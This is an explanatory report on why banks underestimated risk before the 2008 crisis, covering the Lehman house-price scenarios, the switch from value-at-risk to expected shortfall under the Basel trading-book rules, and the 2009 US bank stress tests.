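People who studied the crisis agreed that banks' risk figures had been far too low, but they disagreed about why. Some blamed the mathematics, while others blamed the people who used it, the data and assumptions they put into it, or the pay and fees that rewarded low figures. The remedy depends on which explanation is right. A bank can use data from a longer period or change how it pays its traders, but neither will help if no formula can estimate the chance of a rare disaster.

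### The limits of mathematics

Taleb had argued since the 1990s that nobody can estimate the probability of a rare loss precisely enough to rely on the estimate. Adair Turner, the chairman of Britain's Financial Services Authority, came close to agreeing in *The Turner Review* (2009), his official report on the crisis. The report cited Taleb's *The Black Swan* and criticised a "misplaced reliance on sophisticated maths".

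Turner thought that banks could fix some of the faults in value-at-risk (VaR) by using much more than a year of data and adding stress tests to allow for fat tails, although they could not calculate how severe the tests should be. VaR models also assumed that each firm acted alone, so they showed low risk in the spring of 2007, when the danger to the whole system was high. Regulators could design stress tests that included banks' reactions to one another.

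Turner's deepest objection was that the past may not reveal the odds at all. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished between risk, where the odds can be calculated, and uncertainty, where they can't. Drawing balls from an urn can show what it contains because the contents stay the same. In the mortgage market, lenders responded to years of low defaults by making riskier loans, which is like changing the balls after each draw. Turner concluded that if finance is uncertain in this sense, no regulation can guard against everything, and a government rescue may sometimes be the only defence.

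Turner also argued that the complexity of the mathematics made it harder for directors to use their own judgment and gave them "false assurance" that they could ignore plain signs of danger, such as rapid growth in lending. UBS fits this description, since its managers let a $50 billion position build up without a limit on its size.

But Turner wanted to return to judgment only in some areas. He thought statistical scoring was a better way to assess home loans than an individual bank officer's opinion, and that credit ratings had worked reasonably well until the agencies applied them to overly complex securities. He also pointed out that insurance against large banks defaulting was very cheap just before the crisis. Investors could price it by any method they liked, so the VaR formula cannot be the whole explanation.

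### Useful tools, badly used

Emanuel Derman, who taught financial engineering at Columbia University, and the mathematician Paul Wilmott wanted to reform how people used models. In *The Financial Modelers’ Manifesto* (2009), they warned against confusing "the model with the world". Physicists can repeat an experiment until they know whether a law holds, and the laws of atomic physics are accurate to more than ten decimal places. Derman and Wilmott wrote that finance deals with "the mental world of monetary value", where such accuracy is impossible.

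Turner made a similar comparison with physics, but Derman and Wilmott still wanted modellers to use their models "boldly" to estimate value. They proposed an oath in which modellers would promise to state a model's assumptions and omissions, and not to give its users false comfort about its accuracy.

Derman was harsher at a conference in Frankfurt later that year, where he accused financial executives of overusing models and warned them against "idolatry". According to Risk magazine's *Derman: Overreliance on modelling "the biggest sin"* (2009), he also blamed the modellers, saying CDO modelling had become "a dark secret love of inappropriate mathematical elegance".

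Such an oath would help only if managers want to hear about a model's faults and will act on them. AIG reportedly knew that its model left out collateral calls, and banks kept using the Gaussian copula even though they knew its faults.

### Data from good times

Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Federal Reserve from 1987 to 2006, blamed the data used in risk models. He told Congress on 23 October 2008 that the "whole intellectual edifice" of modern risk management had collapsed in the summer of 2007. He said that banks had generally fed their models data from only the past two decades, "a period of euphoria", and that capital requirements would have been much higher if banks had fitted the models to periods of stress.

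Those two decades included the turmoil of 1998 and the fall in technology shares after 2000, so "euphoria" fits the housing market better than finance as a whole. More data would also have been of limited help, as Moody's found when it added crisis data to its mortgage model.

Greenspan's best-known remark that day came when the committee's chairman, Henry Waxman, pressed him about his opposition to regulation. Greenspan said he had found "a flaw in the model" by which he understood the world. He meant his assumption that banks' self-interest would lead them to protect their shareholders, not a risk model. In his experience, loan officers also knew far more than regulators about the people they lent to. He was therefore admitting that he had trusted bankers' judgment too much.

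### The Lehman scenarios

In *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* (2012), the Federal Reserve economists Foote, Gerardi and Willen make a more precise case that the inputs were wrong. They argue that investors had plenty of data on mortgages and could estimate losses well, but expected house prices to keep rising. Their best evidence is an August 2005 Lehman Brothers report, in which analysts forecast losses on a pool of new subprime loans in five scenarios and gave each a probability.

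| Scenario | House prices | Probability | Forecast loss on the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Rise 11% a year | 15% | 1.4% |
| (unnamed) | Rise 8% a year | 15% | 3.2% |
| Base | Growth slows to 5% a year by the end of 2005 | 50% | 5.6% |
| Pessimistic | Flat for three years, then rise 5% a year | 15% | 11.1% |
| Meltdown | Fall 5% a year for three years, then rise 5% a year | 5% | 17.1% |

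In Lehman's meltdown scenario, house prices fall about 14 percent over three years and losses on the loans reach 17.1 percent. If lenders recover half of what they are owed in each foreclosure, that loss means they foreclose on about a third of the loans. By 2012, analysts expected losses of about 22 percent on similar loans. Foote and colleagues consider the higher loss consistent with Lehman's forecasts because house prices had fallen further than in the meltdown scenario, but weaker lending standards may explain some of the gap.

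Lehman was not unusual. JPMorgan analysts compared losses on 2003 loans across cities where home prices had grown at different rates, and used the differences to predict losses accurately. UBS analysts subtitled a September 2005 presentation "Its (Almost) All About Home Prices".

Lehman's loss model gave roughly the right losses for the house prices that actually followed, even though recent history contained no nationwide fall. This is a fair test because a loss model takes house prices as given. Analysts could estimate the effect of a nationwide fall because they modelled individual loans. A borrower who loses a job can sell the house and repay the loan if the house is worth more than the loan, but foreclosure is often the only outcome if it is worth less. Analysts could lower every house price in the model by 10 percent and see how many more borrowers would be in that position. The result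 is evidence against blaming the loss models alone. It also shows that a model can sometimes describe an event missing from its data if it represents the reasons people default.

The probabilities are harder to defend. Lehman's analysts had no recent nationwide falls in house prices to base them on, so they probably relied on judgment. The crash doesn't by itself prove that a 5 percent probability was too low, because events with a one-in-twenty chance do happen. But the analysts gave an 80 percent probability to price growth of about 5 percent a year or more, even though Robert Shiller had calculated that US house prices rose by less than 1 percent a year after inflation between 1890 and 2004.

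Judgment therefore made a large difference to the overall risk estimate. Weighting each loss in the table by its probability gives an expected loss of 6.0 percent. If the analysts had given the meltdown scenario a 50 percent chance and scaled down the others, the expected loss would have been 11.3 percent with the same loss model.

Whether unprecedented rises in house prices would continue indefinitely may have been a hard question at the time. A commentator at Econlib (2013) considered it easy, and was bewildered that experts failed it when they could answer the hard question of how investments would perform at given house prices. But academic economists disagreed about whether prices were too high, and they had no theory that could predict a fall. JPMorgan's analysts wrote of "early stabilization signs" in December 2006 and "Near bottom" in September 2007, before a November report that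 began "UGLY!" The bank's chief executive had ordered sales of subprime loans before any of these reports, so he did not need a correct forecast of house prices.

The hedge fund manager John Paulson, who had never traded mortgages before, made $15 billion by betting that house prices would fall. His team noticed that prices had risen by 1.4 percent a year after inflation from 1975 to 2000 and by more than 7 percent a year over the next five years. They concluded that prices would have to drop by almost 40 percent to return to trend. If both growth rates are after inflation, the gap is closer to 24 percent, so their judgment was rough even though the bet succeeded. It also did not include a date for the fall, and an investor who made the same bet two years earlier might have run out of money first.

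### Two kinds of analyst in the same bank

Optimism about house prices cannot fully explain the ratings on CDOs, because even Lehman's optimistic view did not justify rating their bonds AAA. Lehman's analysts gave the meltdown scenario a 5 percent probability and expected it to wipe out all but the highest-rated tranches of most subprime deals. A CDO made from BBB tranches would then be almost worthless, so anyone who accepted that probability should have put the chance of losses on its AAA bonds at 5 percent or more. If the limit for a AAA rating is one in 1,000, that is at least fifty times too high.

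Foote and colleagues attribute the error to how banks organised their analysts. Those who modelled CDOs worked separately from those who modelled mortgages. The CDO analysts used past market data, including the price of default insurance on BBB tranches, to estimate how often those tranches would default together. This approach had worked for corporate bonds. But large numbers of BBB tranches had never defaulted at the same time, so the correlation looked low. The mortgage analysts could have shown that a nationwide fall in house prices would hit every pool at once.

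At UBS, mortgage analysts published reports showing that even a small fall in house prices would wipe out BBB tranches, while the bank was creating and holding CDOs made from those tranches. Foote and colleagues ask why the analysts did not warn their co-workers. They suggest that people who saw the danger may have been ignored or may have had little reason to speak up.

### Who gained from a low figure

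Foote and colleagues reject the strongest accusation about incentives, that bankers knowingly sold bad securities to unsuspecting buyers, because insiders lost so much. Six of the ten institutions with the largest mortgage losses by June 2008 owned companies that made subprime loans. Executives at the investment bank Bear Stearns had put their own money into two of its hedge funds, which lost enormous sums on subprime securities in 2007.

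These losses are good evidence against deliberate, industry-wide fraud, but they do not rule out incentives as a cause. A bank can lose billions on a position after its traders have collected bonuses for it. Pay can also reinforce an honest but mistaken belief. Turner described how rising prices increased banks' reported profits and bonuses, which made managers and traders more confident in their strategies.

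Greenspan argued that many securitisers expected to sell their bonds so quickly that they never put their shareholders' money at risk, and so had no reason to check the loans. He proposed making them keep a meaningful part of what they issued. Foote and colleagues doubt that this rule would prevent another crisis, because lenders who expect house prices to rise will gladly keep the loans. They would rather make housing finance able to withstand a large fall in prices. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that making the same mistake as others does not excuse regulators, who let uninformed households bet large multiples of their wealth on house prices.

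Showing that an institution welcomed low estimates of risk requires evidence of what its staff did when a model produced a high one. The clearest example is Griffin and Tang's finding that a rating agency usually made AAA tranches larger than its own model allowed.

### A simple ratio against risk weights

If complicated estimates of risk are unreliable, a cruder measure might work better. Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's head of financial stability, and his colleague Vasileios Madouros tested this idea on bank capital. The cruder measure is the leverage ratio, which divides a bank's capital by its total assets. A risk-weighted ratio first weights each asset by its estimated risk.

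Suppose one bank holds $100 billion of BBB tranches and has $8 billion of capital, while another holds $100 billion of AAA tranches and has $1.6 billion. Under the 2001 American rule, both have a risk-weighted ratio of 8 percent, but their leverage ratios are 8 percent and 1.6 percent. If each bank's assets lose 2 percent of their value, the first still has $6 billion of capital and the second is insolvent.

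In the speech *The dog and the frisbee*, Haldane and Madouros (2012) compared how well the pre-crisis leverage ratios and risk-weighted ratios of about 100 large international banks predicted which banks failed. The leverage ratio was a statistically significant predictor, and the risk-weighted ratio was not. The title refers to a dog that catches a frisbee by following a simple rule of thumb, without calculating the frisbee's path. In the Bank of England's summary of the speech, Haldane says that "you do not fight complexity with complexity".

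In simulations for *Taking uncertainty seriously*, Aikman and colleagues (2021) found that simple methods were more likely to beat complex ones when data were scarce and risks had fat tails. A complex model has more quantities to estimate, so it is more likely to fit chance patterns as if they were real. Aikman and colleagues also found that simple measures, including the leverage ratio, often did better than complex ones at predicting which large banks would fail in the crisis.

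The result doesn't hold for every bank or period. Yang's *Predicting bank failures* examined 417 failures between 2008 and 2012 and found that the leverage ratio was a better predictor than the risk-weighted ratio for large banks, while both mattered for smaller ones. Mariathasan and Merrouche's *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights* (2012) found that the risk-weighted ratio did better in some conditions. Among American banks that failed around 1990, the two ratios predicted failure about equally well one or two years ahead, and the risk-weighted ratio tended to do better over longer periods.

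Banks can also game a simple rule. A leverage requirement demands the same capital for a safe government bond as for a risky loan, so a bank with no capital to spare can raise its expected profit by replacing the bond with the loan. *The Leverage Ratio, Risk-Taking and Bank Stability*, by Grill, Lang and Smith, concluded that banks would take slightly more risk under such a rule, but that the extra capital would more than offset the added risk. Their data on EU banks supported this prediction.

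Many large banks outside the United States had no leverage requirement before the crisis, so they had a strong incentive to lower their risk weights but none to manipulate their leverage ratios. Haldane and Madouros's result could therefore mean that risk weights were too complicated to estimate, that banks had gamed them, or both. Banks might also learn to game the leverage ratio once regulators relied on it, which would make it a poorer predictor.

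### Which explanation fits which failure

One way to find out why a risk figure was wrong is to correct one fault at a time and check whether the figure would then have been right. Lehman's loss model would have given roughly the right answer if it had used the actual fall in house prices. That correction would not have fixed a CDO model that estimated correlation only from past market data, because the model had no input for house prices. Its analysts needed a different method, which mortgage analysts already had. A perfect house-price forecast would not have fixed AIG's default model either, because the model left out collateral calls.

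Turner's and Taleb's objection is strongest against claims to know the probability of a disaster. Nobody could have proved in 2005 that the meltdown scenario had a probability of 20 percent rather than 5. But a bank could have used Lehman's loss forecasts to estimate its own losses in that scenario without settling on a probability. Firms that had their own models for valuing super-senior tranches also did better, which is hard to reconcile with a general case against models.

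People's responses to results they didn't like help separate incentives from honest optimism. Optimism is enough to explain why staff at UBS rejected severe stress scenarios, but competition for business, not optimism, explains why S&P's analysts moved their results towards those of Moody's.

The evidence suggests that banks underestimated mortgage losses mainly because they were wrong about house prices. Because of poor CDO models, those losses reached bonds that banks considered almost riskless, and incentives made it less likely that anyone would correct the figures. This gives little support to the idea that judgment was safer than modelling. The loss estimates in Lehman's table came from a model and were roughly right, but the probabilities that made subprime bonds look attractive were probably the analysts' own opinion.

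## The replacement of value-at-risk by expected shortfall

Greenspan complained that banks had fitted their models to calm periods. In July 2009 the Basel Committee adopted a stopgap remedy, which kept value-at-risk (VaR) but made banks add a second VaR calculated from a year of market stress. In a longer review from 2012 to 2019, the Committee replaced VaR with expected shortfall (ES), the average loss in the worst cases, and restricted which risks banks could model.

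### A second VaR from a year of stress

Stressed VaR uses a bank's current positions but takes market data from a continuous 12-month period of severe stress. The Basel Committee suggested that a period covering the losses of 2007 and 2008 would suit many portfolios. The capital requirement became

max(VaR, *m* × average VaR) + max(sVaR, *m*ₛ × average sVaR),

where sVaR is stressed VaR, the averages cover the last sixty business days, and both multipliers are at least 3.

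In an earlier example, a $100 million portfolio with a daily volatility of 1 percent needed $22 million of capital. If volatility in the stress year was 3 percent, stressed VaR adds $66 million, for a total of $88 million. If a calm year then halves current volatility, the total falls by one eighth, to $77 million, whereas under the old rule the capital requirement would have fallen by half.

The 2009 package, which regulators call Basel 2.5, also added a charge for defaults and downgrades and moved most securitizations from banks' models to fixed charges. Under the standardised approach, the regulators' own formula, banks had to hold 1.6 cents of capital per dollar of AAA mortgage securities in the trading book, and 3.2 cents per dollar of AAA bonds from CDOs made of such securities. At the higher rate, UBS's $50 billion of super-senior tranches would have required $1.6 billion of capital,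 compared with about $110 million in the earlier VaR calculation. That would have covered only 7 percent of the eventual write-down, but it would have made the trade much less attractive, because a profit of $100 million a year is a return of about 90 percent on $110 million and 6 percent on $1.6 billion.

According to DerivSource, the Committee estimated in its impact study that the changes would double or triple average trading book capital, excluding certain corporate credit trades.

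The Basel Committee's *Explanatory note on the minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2019) acknowledges that stressed VaR, like ordinary VaR, did not account for losses with a probability below 1 percent, which encouraged banks to hold positions that looked safe in normal conditions. Supervisors also backtested only ordinary VaR, so no bank had to compare its stressed figure with actual losses.

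### Averaging the worst losses

In May 2012 the Committee proposed a change of measure in the Basel Committee's *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2012), the first of three consultation papers. Expected shortfall at the 97.5 percent level is the average loss in the worst 2.5 percent of outcomes. For any confidence level *α*,

ES*_α* = (1 / (1 − *α*)) ∫*_α*¹ VaR*ᵤ* d*u*,

which is the average of VaR over all confidence levels from *α* to 100 percent.

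Suppose a bank has two independent loans, each with a 4 percent chance of losing $100, and measures risk at the 95 percent level. Each loan has a 96 percent chance of no loss, so its VaR is zero. Its ES is the average loss in the worst 5 percent of outcomes. The bank loses $100 in four of those five percentage points and nothing in the fifth, so the ES is $80.

For the pair, the chance of no default is 0.96², or 92.16 percent. The chance of exactly one default is 7.68 percent, and the chance of two is 0.16 percent. Since 92.16 percent is less than 95, VaR is $100. The worst 5 percent of outcomes contain 0.16 points with a loss of $200 and 4.84 points with a loss of $100, so ES is

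(0.16 × 200 + 4.84 × 100) / 5 = $103.20.

The last column of the table shows what happens if the loans always default together.

| Measure at 95% | One loan | Two independent loans | Two loans that always default together |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaR | 0 | $100 | 0 |
| ES | $80 | $103 | $160 |

VaR is higher for the independent loans than for the loans that default together, even though the independent loans are less risky. ES is higher for the loans that default together, and ES for the independent pair is lower than the sum of the ES for each loan.

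In 1999 Philippe Artzner and three co-authors proposed four conditions for a sensible measure of risk, and called a measure that meets them coherent. A portfolio that loses at least as much as another in every outcome must have at least as high a risk. Doubling every position must double the risk. Adding a dollar of cash must reduce the risk by a dollar. The fourth condition, subadditivity, is that the risk of two portfolios held together must not exceed the sum of their separate risks. VaR can violate subadditivity, as the loans show, whereas ES meets all four conditions. The sum of the ES of a bank's trading desks is therefore an upper limit on the bank's total ES. The same sum for VaR may be zero even when the desks together have a VaR of $100.

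### Why the Committee chose 97.5 percent

The existing standard was VaR at 99 percent. ES at 99 percent would have been higher for every ordinary portfolio, so the Basel Committee lowered the confidence level when it changed the measure. Its second consultation paper, *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013), explained that ES at 97.5 percent would capture a broadly similar level of risk. The table confirms this for three distributions. Each figure is a multiple of the distribution's scale parameter, which for the bell curve is the standard deviation, so the relevant comparison is within each row.

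| Distribution of losses | VaR at 99% | ES at 97.5% | ES divided by VaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 2.33 | 2.34 | 1.005 |
| Student's *t*, four degrees of freedom | 3.75 | 3.99 | 1.07 |
| Student's *t*, three degrees of freedom | 4.54 | 5.04 | 1.11 |

Danielsson and Zhou (2016), in *Why risk is so hard to measure*, concluded from similar ratios that VaR and ES are usually equally informative, and that a bank could get ES by multiplying VaR by a small constant. This holds when losses follow a smooth distribution, but not when a position has a small chance of one very large loss.

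Suppose a portfolio's daily results follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $1 million, so its VaR is $2.33 million and its ES is $2.34 million. A trader then sells a contract that has an independent 0.5 percent chance each day of costing $100 million. The portfolio's VaR rises by about 10 percent, to $2.57 million, while its ES rises to about $22 million.

However, ES reflects the danger only if the model includes that 0.5 percent chance. With the daily volatility of 0.01 percent assumed earlier for UBS's super-senior tranches, switching from VaR to ES would have raised the one-day risk estimate for the $50 billion position only from $11.6 million to $11.7 million.

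### The cost in data

ES also depends on the losses that a bank has the least information about. In a year of 250 trading days, only about six fall in the worst 2.5 percent. If a bank estimates the $100 million risk from one year of past results, there is a 29 percent chance that the loss never occurred in that year, in which case the estimate omits it.

The Committee expected ES at 97.5 percent to be generally more stable than VaR at 99 percent and often less sensitive to extreme observations. Danielsson and Zhou found the opposite for fat-tailed losses. They studied historical simulation, the method that applies past market moves to current positions, and assumed that daily losses were independent. In large samples, the variance of the ES estimate divided by that of the VaR estimate, each measured relative to its true value, is approximately

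4(*a* − 1) / 5(*a* − 2),

where *a* is the tail index, which is lower for fatter tails. At an index of 3, the ES estimate has 60 percent more variance. At 4 it has 20 percent more, and at 6 the two are equal. With a bell curve, ES has 20 percent less variance, so the Committee was right about thin tails. But Danielsson and Zhou considered a range of 2 to 5 more than wide enough for the tails commonly observed in markets, and in that range ES is the less precise measure.

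More troubling, they could barely distinguish either measure's forecasts from random noise when they used the smallest samples, which banks often use in practice. The estimates needed about fifty years of daily data to behave as large-sample theory predicts, and no bank has that much data on its newer products.

Regulators have to consider how easily banks can manipulate a risk measure as well as how precise it is. In a later version of the paper, Danielsson and Zhou (2017) still found VaR more accurate, but also found that a bank could easily and deliberately under-report it without breaking any rule. A bank has the most reason to do this when the figure determines how much capital it must hold. For setting capital, a regulator may therefore prefer a noisier measure that includes losses beyond the 99th percentile to a more precise one that traders can evade.

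### Can anyone check an ES forecast?

A supervisor can score two models to find out which forecasts VaR better. For VaR at 99 percent, a suitable rule adds 99 points for every dollar by which a loss exceeds the forecast and one point for every dollar by which it falls below the forecast. A forecaster gets the lowest expected score by reporting the true VaR. Statisticians call a measure elicitable if a rule with this property exists for it.

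The statistician Tilmann Gneiting proved in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) that ES is not elicitable. An example at the 95 percent level shows why. A certain loss of $80 has an ES of $80, and so does a loan with a 4 percent chance of losing $100. Now toss a coin to decide which of the two the bank holds. It has a 2 percent chance of losing $100 and a 50 percent chance of losing $80, so the average over the worst 5 percent is

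(2 × 100 + 3 × 80) / 5 = $88.

If a scoring rule made $80 the best forecast for each position, $80 would also be the best forecast after the coin toss, because the expected score is the average of the two positions' expected scores. But the correct forecast is $88, so no such rule can exist.

The mathematician Paul Embrechts, who had co-written the 2001 critique of VaR, argued for keeping VaR. Risk magazine reported his view in *Mooted VAR substitute cannot be back-tested, says top quant*. He said ES could not be properly backtested and so failed one of the Committee's criteria for the new rules.

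Gneiting's proof was a weaker objection than it first appeared, because it concerns comparing two models, and a supervisor can still check a single model by comparing its ES with the average loss on days when losses exceeded VaR. According to *Multinomial VaR Backtests* (2016), ES also satisfies "backtestability", a separate concept that Carlo Acerbi and Balázs Székely introduced.

Tobias Fissler and Johanna Ziegel then answered the objection about comparisons. In *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle* (2015), they proved that, under mild conditions, a rule can score forecasts of VaR and ES together. Gneiting joined them in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk* (2015), which explains how to test whether one model's average score is significantly better than another's. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) notes that the method can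 compare only joint forecasts of VaR and ES, not ES forecasts alone.

Regulators chose the easier course of continuing to backtest VaR, which they considered sufficient, according to Carver in *Back-testing expected shortfall*. But this leaves out the tail losses that were the main reason for the change. *Multinomial VaR Backtests* suggests a compromise of counting exceptions at several confidence levels at once. A model that passes at all of them has probably estimated much of the tail correctly, though even the best test still has only about six relevant days of data a year.

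### Limits on what banks may model

A new formula alone would not have corrected UBS's figures, so the other parts of the reform may matter more. The Committee published its standard in January 2016 and revised it in January 2019. The standard requires banks to calculate ES from a period of severe stress. This calculation replaces the separate VaR and stressed VaR of 2009.

Many of a bank's current risk factors (the interest rates, share prices and other market variables that affect its positions) have no data from the stress period. The 2013 paper therefore proposed a two-step calculation. A bank first calculates ES for the stress period using only factors with a long history. It then multiplies the result by the ratio of today's ES with all factors to today's ES with the smaller set. If the smaller set gives $30 million in the stress period and $10 million today, and the full set gives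 $12 million today, the bank uses $36 million. This method protects against a repetition of past stress, but a bank that had applied it to mortgage securities in 2006 would have found no nationwide fall in house prices in its recent data.

The old rules assumed that a bank could sell or hedge any trading position within ten days. The new standard gives each type of risk factor a liquidity horizon, the time a bank would need to exit or hedge a position in a stressed market without materially moving the price. In 2013 the Committee proposed horizons from ten days to one year. If losses grow with the square root of time, a 60-day horizon raises ES to about 2.4 times its ten-day value. UBS's CDO desk had believed it could sell $50 billion of tranches at short notice. Under the new rules, that belief would not have reduced its capital requirement.

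The Committee also limited the benefit of diversification, even though one argument for ES was that it rewards diversification. Banks average two figures, one with full diversification across classes of risk and one that adds the classes together. For example, if interest-rate risk and share-price risk each have an ES of $100 million, are independent and follow bell curves, the combined ES is $141 million and the sum is $200 million, so the bank uses the average, $171 million. The Committee didn't trust estimated correlations, because diversification that banks had measured in historical data disappeared in the crisis.

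Supervisors now approve models separately for each trading desk, so they can reject one model without forcing the whole bank to change its method. A desk must pass a backtest and a profit-and-loss attribution test, which checks whether the risk model includes the factors that drive the desk's daily results. Under the 2019 revision, a desk with a borderline attribution result must hold extra capital, and one that clearly fails must use the standardised approach. The attribution test should expose a model that omits an important market price, but it would have been less useful for super-senior tranches before the crisis, because banks that kept valuing them near face value recorded almost no daily losses for a model to explain.

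Some risk factors have too little data to model. The 2019 revision lets a bank model a factor only if it has at least four real price observations in each 90-day period, or 100 over the previous year. If a factor meets neither condition, the bank must set capital for it with a stress test. Banks also cannot use internal models for securitisations. The Basel Committee assigned these products to the standardised approach, writing in 2013 that it remained sceptical that banks' models could adequately capture the products' risks.

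That paper also proposed a cruder check, the ratio of the capital a model required for a desk to the desk's total exposure. A desk with too low a ratio would lose permission to use its model or have to hold more capital. UBS's super-senior position in the earlier example, with about $110 million of capital for $50 billion of tranches, would have had a ratio of 0.2 percent. The check needs no assumption about volatility or correlation and addresses UBS's error more directly than ES does, but the Committee did not include it in the tests that desks must pass under the final standard.

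The output floor has a similar purpose for the bank as a whole. The Committee adopted it in December 2017, after raising the idea of a floor in the 2012 proposals. A bank's total risk-weighted assets (its assets multiplied by their risk weights) cannot fall below 72.5 percent of the figure under the standardised approaches. Suppose a bank's models produce $600 billion and the standardised approaches produce $1,000 billion. The bank must use $725 billion, so its basic 8 percent capital requirement rises from $48 billion to $58 billion. The floor limits how much a bank can gain from an optimistic model, but it also reduces the reward for accurately measuring low risks.

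The Basel Committee softened the standard before any of it took effect. In January 2016 it had estimated that the standard would raise market risk capital by 22 percent for the median bank and by a weighted average of 40 percent. In later data from 37 banks, market risk made up 4.4 percent of total risk-weighted assets under Basel 2.5, 7.2 percent under the 2016 standard and 5.3 percent under the 2019 version. The revision removed about two thirds of the increase. The Committee said that some charges had proved too high for the actual risk, and that the rules on risk factors banks could not model had a much greater impact than it had estimated.

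### Adoption in the EU, the UK and the US

The Committee originally set a starting date of 1 January 2019 and later moved it to 1 January 2022. In October 2026, none of the EU, the UK and the US yet required banks to use ES to calculate capital for trading risk, though regulators in all three still planned to introduce it. They delayed it more because of competition between banks than because of doubts about the measure.

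The EU began applying all the other Basel III standards on 1 January 2025 but postponed the trading rules twice. In June 2025 the European Commission set their start date at 1 January 2027. It could not postpone them again, so it turned to amending the requirements. On 4 June 2026 it adopted an act with temporary relief and multipliers to offset the increase in capital requirements. Regulation Tomorrow's *Commission adopts delegated regulation amending market risk requirements* (2026) explains that the Commission expected other major jurisdictions to start later and wanted to preserve a level playing field for EU banks. The consultancy iason described an April draft in which a bank could choose a multiplier that capped the increase relative to Basel 2.5. In August 2026 the European Parliament and the Council were still examining the act, according to the European Banking Authority (2026).

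In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) published final rules in January 2026. Most take effect on 1 January 2027, but the rules for internal models follow a year later. Regulation Tomorrow's *Implementation of Basel 3.1* (2026) reports that banks keep their existing model permissions until then. The PRA's reason for the delay, quoted by IFR, was that large international trading firms are the main users of internal models and would face high costs if the rules differed between countries.

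On 19 June 2026 the PRA proposed further changes to the internal model rules. The proposals would extend the monitoring period for the profit-and-loss attribution test from one year to three, according to MLex's *UK prudential watchdog sets out plans for market risk internal model approach* (2026). They would also lower the data thresholds for illiquid risk factors. Pithia and Lagan, in *FRTB regulation*, expect the package to encourage more banks to use internal models, whereas the original review aimed to make regulators less dependent on them.

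American regulators were the furthest from replacing VaR. They proposed their version of the rules in 2023, met strong opposition and issued a new proposal in March 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Fact Sheet on Proposals* (2026) says the new proposal would replace VaR with a measure based on expected shortfall that "better accounts for tail risk". Mondaq's *US banking agencies propose sweeping overhaul of capital framework* notes that the proposal departs from the Basel standard by rejecting the output floor for market risk. Comments closed on 18 June, and final rules would take effect two calendar quarters after adoption, according to Aschettino and Pippett's *Federal Reserve and banking agencies announce sweeping overhaul of bank capital rules*. Even adoption immediately after comments closed would therefore have left VaR in place until about the end of 2026. According to Debevoise (2026),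 the agencies expected the new rules, together with changes to stress testing, to reduce banks' capital requirements modestly.

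## Supervisory stress tests after 2009

Unlike value-at-risk and expected shortfall, a stress test attaches no probability to losses. Supervisors choose a scenario, such as a deep recession, and use models to estimate how much each bank would lose in it. Suppose a bank has $100 billion of home loans and $8 billion of capital. A model estimates that if house prices fell 30 percent, the bank would lose $7 billion on its loans and earn $2 billion over the same period. That would leave it with $3 billion of capital, and supervisors would decide whether that is enough.

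This division of work is sensible, since Lehman's analysts had been better at estimating losses for a given fall in house prices than at judging how likely the fall was. But somebody still has to choose a severe enough scenario, and staff at UBS had discarded a severe one as unrealistic.

### Nineteen firms and two scenarios

In February 2009 US supervisors began testing the 19 largest bank holding companies, which held two thirds of the banking system's assets. The Federal Reserve published the results on 7 May in *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009). Supervisors estimated each firm's losses for 2009 and 2010 in two scenarios. The baseline followed the consensus of economic forecasters, and the "more adverse" scenario was a deeper and longer recession. In the more adverse scenario, according to the financial site Ticker, unemployment reached 8.9 percent in 2009 and 10.3 percent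 in 2010, while house prices fell by 22 percent and then by another 7 percent.

Supervisors gave the firms a range of loss rates for each type of loan, based on past losses at large banks and on statistical models. Firms could depart from a range if they had evidence that their loans were different. Supervisors then checked the firms' figures against their own benchmarks and settled on a final estimate. All the rates in the table cover two years.

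| Type of loan | Range for the baseline | Range for the more adverse scenario | Final estimate, more adverse scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mortgages | 5–6% | 7–8.5% | 8.8% |
| Second mortgages and home equity loans | 9–12% | 12–16% | 13.8% |
| Business loans | 3–4% | 5–8% | 6.1% |
| Commercial property | 5–7.5% | 9–12% | 8.5% |
| Credit cards | 12–17% | 18–20% | 22.5% |

The final estimates for first mortgages and credit cards were above the suggested ranges, and the estimate for commercial property was below its range. The estimated loss across all loans was 9.1 percent, more than US commercial banks had lost in any two years since 1920. Including losses on securities and trading, the estimated total was about $600 billion.

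The 19 firms had $837 billion of Tier 1 capital, the regulators' main category, which includes preferred shares. Only $413 billion of it was common equity, which absorbs losses first. Supervisors wanted each firm to finish 2010 with Tier 1 capital above 6 percent of its risk-weighted assets and common equity above 4 percent. Firms had already recognised $64 billion of the losses when they bought other banks, and supervisors expected $363 billion of revenue to help cover the rest, leaving $172 billion to come out of capital. If taxes and dividends are ignored and risk-weighted assets stay at $7.8 trillion, the firms as a group would have had Tier 1 capital of 8.5 percent, above the target, but common equity of only 3.1 percent, below it.

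Ten firms had a combined capital shortfall of $185 billion, measured from the end of 2008. By May they had sold assets, converted other kinds of capital into common equity and earned more than the scenario assumed, which reduced the shortfall to about $75 billion.

Unemployment averaged 9.3 percent in 2009, higher than supervisors had assumed even in their more adverse scenario, although house prices fell much less than they had assumed.

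### Why investors believed the results

Michael Barr worked at the Treasury in 2009 and later became the Federal Reserve's head of bank supervision. In his speech *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*, Barr (2025) recalled that large banks could not credibly say how much they might lose on mortgages, so investors assumed the worst. Supervisors could examine every bank's loans and publish comparable figures. After they did, bank shares recovered and the cost of insuring large banks' debt fell back to where it had been before the worst of the crisis. Nine of the ten firms that had to raise capital found private funding within the six-month deadline. The tenth, the lender GMAC, received more money from the Treasury.

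Public support for the banks makes it hard to say how much of this was due to the test. The Treasury had offered to buy preferred shares, convertible into common equity, from firms that needed capital until they could raise it privately. It already held $216 billion of preferred shares in the 19 firms and was willing to consider exchanging them for convertible ones. The government was also guaranteeing banks' borrowing. Investors therefore had less reason to care whether the loss estimates were exactly right, since a firm with a shortfall would probably get capital from either private investors or the Treasury.

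Barr himself said that the Treasury's backstop played a big role. It probably also made supervisors more willing to publish bad news, because announcing a shortfall that nobody could fill might have started a run. Share prices in general had been rising since March, which makes the test's effect even harder to isolate. The test and the backstop may have worked best together, with the test showing how much capital firms lacked and the Treasury making sure they could get it.

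### From a yearly examination to a capital requirement

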